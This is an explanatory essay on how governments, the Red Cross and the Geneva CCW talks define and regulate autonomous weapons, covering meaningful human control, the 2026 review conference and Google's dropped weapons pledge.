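A state legislature can declare what a machine is by majority vote, but a useful treaty on autonomous weapons needs the consent of countries that build them. Diplomats have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. These talks are the longest international attempt to ban a class of machine by its autonomy. In November 2026, the convention's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

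Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons are defined by what they do rather than how they look. Campaigners call them "killer robots", which suggests a mechanical soldier. A military drone is not necessarily autonomous, because a remote pilot may make every decision about force, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

### The talks from 2014 to 2025

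Experts held their first informal meeting in May 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met since 2017. In 2019, the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but none of the principles bans a specific weapon.

In 2023, the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so governments could work on the content while disagreeing about its legal force. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it from session to session. By September 2025, 42 countries thought the draft was good enough to begin negotiations.

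Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* blames the slow progress partly on disagreement over how to define the weapons. People also disagree about whether they exist yet. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported in November that some experts thought the world was months away from weapons that choose their own targets and decide to kill. But Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s, and Just Security argues that it already fits the American definition.

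### Four official definitions

The American definition dates from 2012. The current version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after somebody has switched it on. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the older text used "human operator". Dropping "human" changes little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

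The important word is "select". A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has chosen the target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count. A semi-autonomous missile may still track its target, steer towards it and time its attack.

Just Security tests this distinction with a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the directive does not make clear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander chose or are now selecting targets themselves.

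The two American definitions also overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A change in orders or a software setting could therefore make the same drone an autonomous weapon.

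British doctrine set a much higher threshold for autonomy. In a 2011 note and again in 2017, the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would also interpret its surroundings and choose among possible courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry called a machine that only followed rules "automated", however complicated the rules were.

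China gave the expert group a list of five characteristics in 2018 and used it again in 2022 to describe an unacceptable weapon:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of the conditions and the target
- it learns by itself and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations"

On the natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. China would allow other autonomous weapons, even highly autonomous ones, if they stayed under human control.

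In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This definition is almost as wide as the American one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the committee's latest appeal to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The 2021 position suggests limits on the kinds of target, on the area and duration of an attack, and on use near civilians. It also requires a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

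### The definitions on four weapons

Three existing weapons and one imaginary one show how far apart these lines are. A modern naval mine waits on the seabed until its sensors detect a ship's magnetic field or engine noise. A missile-defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, finds an incoming missile by radar and can fire automatically. A loitering munition, such as Harpy, circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The imaginary weapon reasons like an officer and can turn a general's broad aim into a plan of attack.

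| Weapon | American directive | British doctrine | China's conditions | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Fits the definition, but the directive excludes mines | Automated | Not banned, because it does not learn | Restricted, or banned if its effects are unpredictable |
| Missile-defence gun | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review when it defends a crewed ship under supervision | Automated | Not banned, because its crew can switch it off | Restricted |
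| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Autonomous, and needs senior review | Automated | Not banned, because it does not learn and attacks only radars | Restricted, or banned if its effects are unpredictable |
| Machine that reasons like an officer | Autonomous if it can select targets and fire | Autonomous | Not banned if it obeys an order to stop | Banned if it targets people or is unpredictable |

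The British and Chinese definitions cover none of the three weapons in service, because the British one requires something close to a human-like mind and the Chinese one something close to a runaway machine. Britain acknowledged in its 2017 doctrine that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist. China's definition would also miss some future weapons, such as a drone that hunted people and taught itself new tactics but could be switched off. It mostly bans weapons that no sensible army would want, since they could not be stopped and would attack regardless of the target.

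The American definition, which draws the line at target selection, has the opposite problem. It covers weapons that navies have used for decades, so the directive has to make exceptions for them. The directive excludes mines by name. It also exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attack and fire only at equipment. The speed of such attacks is a good reason for this exemption. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, which is hardly enough time for a sailor to approve each burst of fire.

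Exemptions of this kind are sensible, but they are based on the weapon's purpose rather than its autonomy. The gun and the loitering munition both select targets without help, but the directive treats them differently because the gun protects sailors on their own ship while the munition searches for targets to attack.

A machine that reasons like an officer might never fire a weapon. It could instead draw up a list of targets for a human pilot to bomb. Just Security describes plans for "agentic warfare", in which AI systems propose courses of action to commanders, and finds it unclear where these systems would fall under the American definitions. British doctrine would count the planner as autonomous, since its test was about understanding. A definition that covers only weapons could restrict a simple mine but not the machine with the most influence over who is killed.

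### Whose interests each line serves

The United States can use a broad definition because the directive imposes mild consequences on weapons that meet it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in the department's policy. Horowitz (2025), who previously ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, makes the same point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

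The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks. American diplomats have also argued in Geneva that more precise targeting could spare civilians. This could be true of some weapons, and it is a fair objection to a total ban. But Washington also has a strong military interest in autonomous weapons. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. On 30 September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

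The British definition let ministers promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons without giving up anything they had. The Ministry of Defence wanted to distinguish automation from real autonomy, so that people would not credit drones with judgement they lacked. This was a reasonable use of the word "autonomy", but as a basis for policy it also protected projects such as Taranis, an experimental combat drone designed to fly with little human input. In 2018, a House of Lords committee called the definition out of step with those of most other governments and asked for a new one, but the ministry refused.

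In 2018, China said that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. This position suits a country that wants credit for supporting a ban and also wants to keep developing its own weapons. China says it divides autonomous weapons into two groups so that a treaty can forbid the unacceptable ones and keep the others safe and controllable. The principle is sound, since the Red Cross gives nearly the same reason for its own division, but China's version forbids too little.

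The Red Cross has no weapons of its own to shield from a ban, and it draws its line to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. The laws of war forbid attacks on people who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that present technology cannot interpret signals from context as a human can, so it may misread them. A machine may recognise a rifle and a uniform but miss that the man holding the rifle is trying to put it down. This is why the Red Cross would ban weapons that target people but allow a gun that shoots at missiles, although both may be equally autonomous.

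Its proposal is the most useful of the four for a treaty, but "unpredictable" is a matter of degree. Engineers can predict what kind of radar a loitering munition will attack without knowing which one it will attack, or when. An inspector would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much. The ban on targeting people is easier to apply, except when they are inside a vehicle.

### Meaningful human control

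In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 argued that every attack should be under "meaningful human control". This would let negotiators describe what a person must know and do without first deciding how intelligent or independent the machine is.

Legal limits on weapons that operate without human control are older than computers. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines allows drifting contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". This rule limits how long a mine can stay dangerous without anyone in charge, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the mine chooses its targets.

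Under this approach, the same weapon can be legal in one place and illegal in another. Suppose a commander sends a radar-hunting drone over an empty desert for 20 minutes. She knows that the only radar there belongs to an enemy missile battery, so she has a good idea of what the drone will hit. If she lets it fly all day near a city with a civilian airport, she has much less control, even though the drone is no more autonomous.

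Many governments accept that humans must have some role, but they cannot agree on what to call it. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Just Security considers "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a debate over "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

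These critics are right that the requirement depends mostly on how one reads the word "meaningful". A general could call his control meaningful because he approved the weapon's software a year ago, while a campaigner might insist that someone watch every strike. A flexible rule can allow for the different precautions needed in a desert and a city, but one this flexible leaves each army to judge its own conduct.

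A second criticism is that a person can be present without controlling much. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had misclassified the plane as an enemy missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, acted on that error. Drone swarms could make this problem worse. If one operator supervises 30 drones and each proposes a target once a minute, the operator has two seconds for each proposal.

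The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea more exact in a 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and can accept moral responsibility for what it does. The Patriot battery failed the first condition because it did not respond to its commanders' strong reasons not to shoot down an ally. On this account, having a person fire the weapon is neither enough for control nor always necessary.

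The conditions are a better guide than the phrase alone, but they would be hard to write into a treaty. An inspector can check whether a weapon has an off switch, but may not be able to tell whether its behaviour responds to its commander's reasons until something has gone wrong.

The example of a machine that reasons like an officer shows that this approach does not entirely avoid questions about minds. Commanders already give human officers an aim and let them work out the method, and few people object that a general has little control over what a captain does minute by minute. The main difference between the captain and the machine seems to be that a court can try the captain for a war crime. Whether someone would give a machine similar freedom may therefore depend on whether they think it could bear responsibility. If they think it could not, they would insist that a human answer for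 each attack.

### The expert group's definition

The definition in the December 2025 draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts comes closest to the American one. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in these tasks.

An earlier draft had only "select and engage". Whether to add "identify" was one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The definition now covers only weapons that perform all three tasks alone, instead of two. A commander could identify a column of vehicles as hostile, leave the weapon to choose among them, and argue that the weapon was outside the definition.

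According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored "identify" and added a subparagraph under which a weapon still meets the definition even if a human has set the parameters of its targets. Programming a drone to attack "enemy radars" would therefore not exempt it. The subparagraph closes the most obvious gap, but pointing out a particular column is more than setting parameters, so the commander's argument might still hold.

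The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's characterisation of the weapons, its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply, but complained that countries including Russia and the United States had weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability and explainability.

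These deletions affect the definition of what is banned. Without predictability, the text loses the idea behind half of the Red Cross's proposed prohibition. A rule against weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war adds fairly little, because the law already forbids armies to use them. It would help if countries agreed on which weapons those are, but they have been avoiding that question.

### The November 2026 conference

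The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. More than half of the convention's 128 parties already supported negotiations on binding rules. In a United Nations General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

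The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block the rest. Delegates failed to overcome Russian objections in an all-night session, and the conference ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The expert group has two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding.

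Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed. Both descriptions are defensible, because governments have moved from listing elements to producing an instrument but have promised nothing about its legal force. The next decision will also need consensus, so Russia and the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026, unless their interests change.

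Supporters of a ban could leave the CCW and negotiate a separate treaty, as opponents of landmines did with the Ottawa Convention. The countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would probably not join. But WGCU notes that the United States, which never ratified the Ottawa Convention, gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. This is modest evidence that a treaty can influence countries that refuse to join it.

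An outside treaty would still need a definition. Campaigners against landmines had an easier task, since they could define an anti-personnel mine as one that explodes because a person is near it or touches it. An inspector can check that by examining the device. The inspector might learn much less from examining an Altius drone, since it is semi-autonomous partly because of how its operators have agreed to use it.

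### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google adopted a set of AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google also decided not to renew its Maven contract, though it said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

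The pledge did not depend on autonomy, so it covered remotely piloted armed drones as well as fully autonomous ones. It was less clear whether it covered systems that are not themselves meant to injure people, such as a gun that shoots down missiles. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage might "directly facilitate" injury if a pilot then bombs those vehicles, or it might count as mere analysis. Google itself decided how to interpret the wording, as AI companies did with their later promises to pause.

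Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They also argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. This second argument is serious, because if authoritarian states are going to build these weapons anyway, a company's refusal may mainly weaken the countries whose laws it prefers. But the argument was already reasonable in 2018, so changes in competition and politics probably explain the timing better than a new moral insight does.

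In its revised principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Like the diplomats, Google went from forbidding a kind of machine to describing a human role. It also chose the same flexible adjective as the Pentagon, "appropriate".

A year later, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, partly over the use of its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security cites the dispute as an example of why the definitions need tightening. A company that refuses to supply "fully autonomous" weapons still has to decide whether that includes a drone that can do everything by itself but waits for an operator to press a button.
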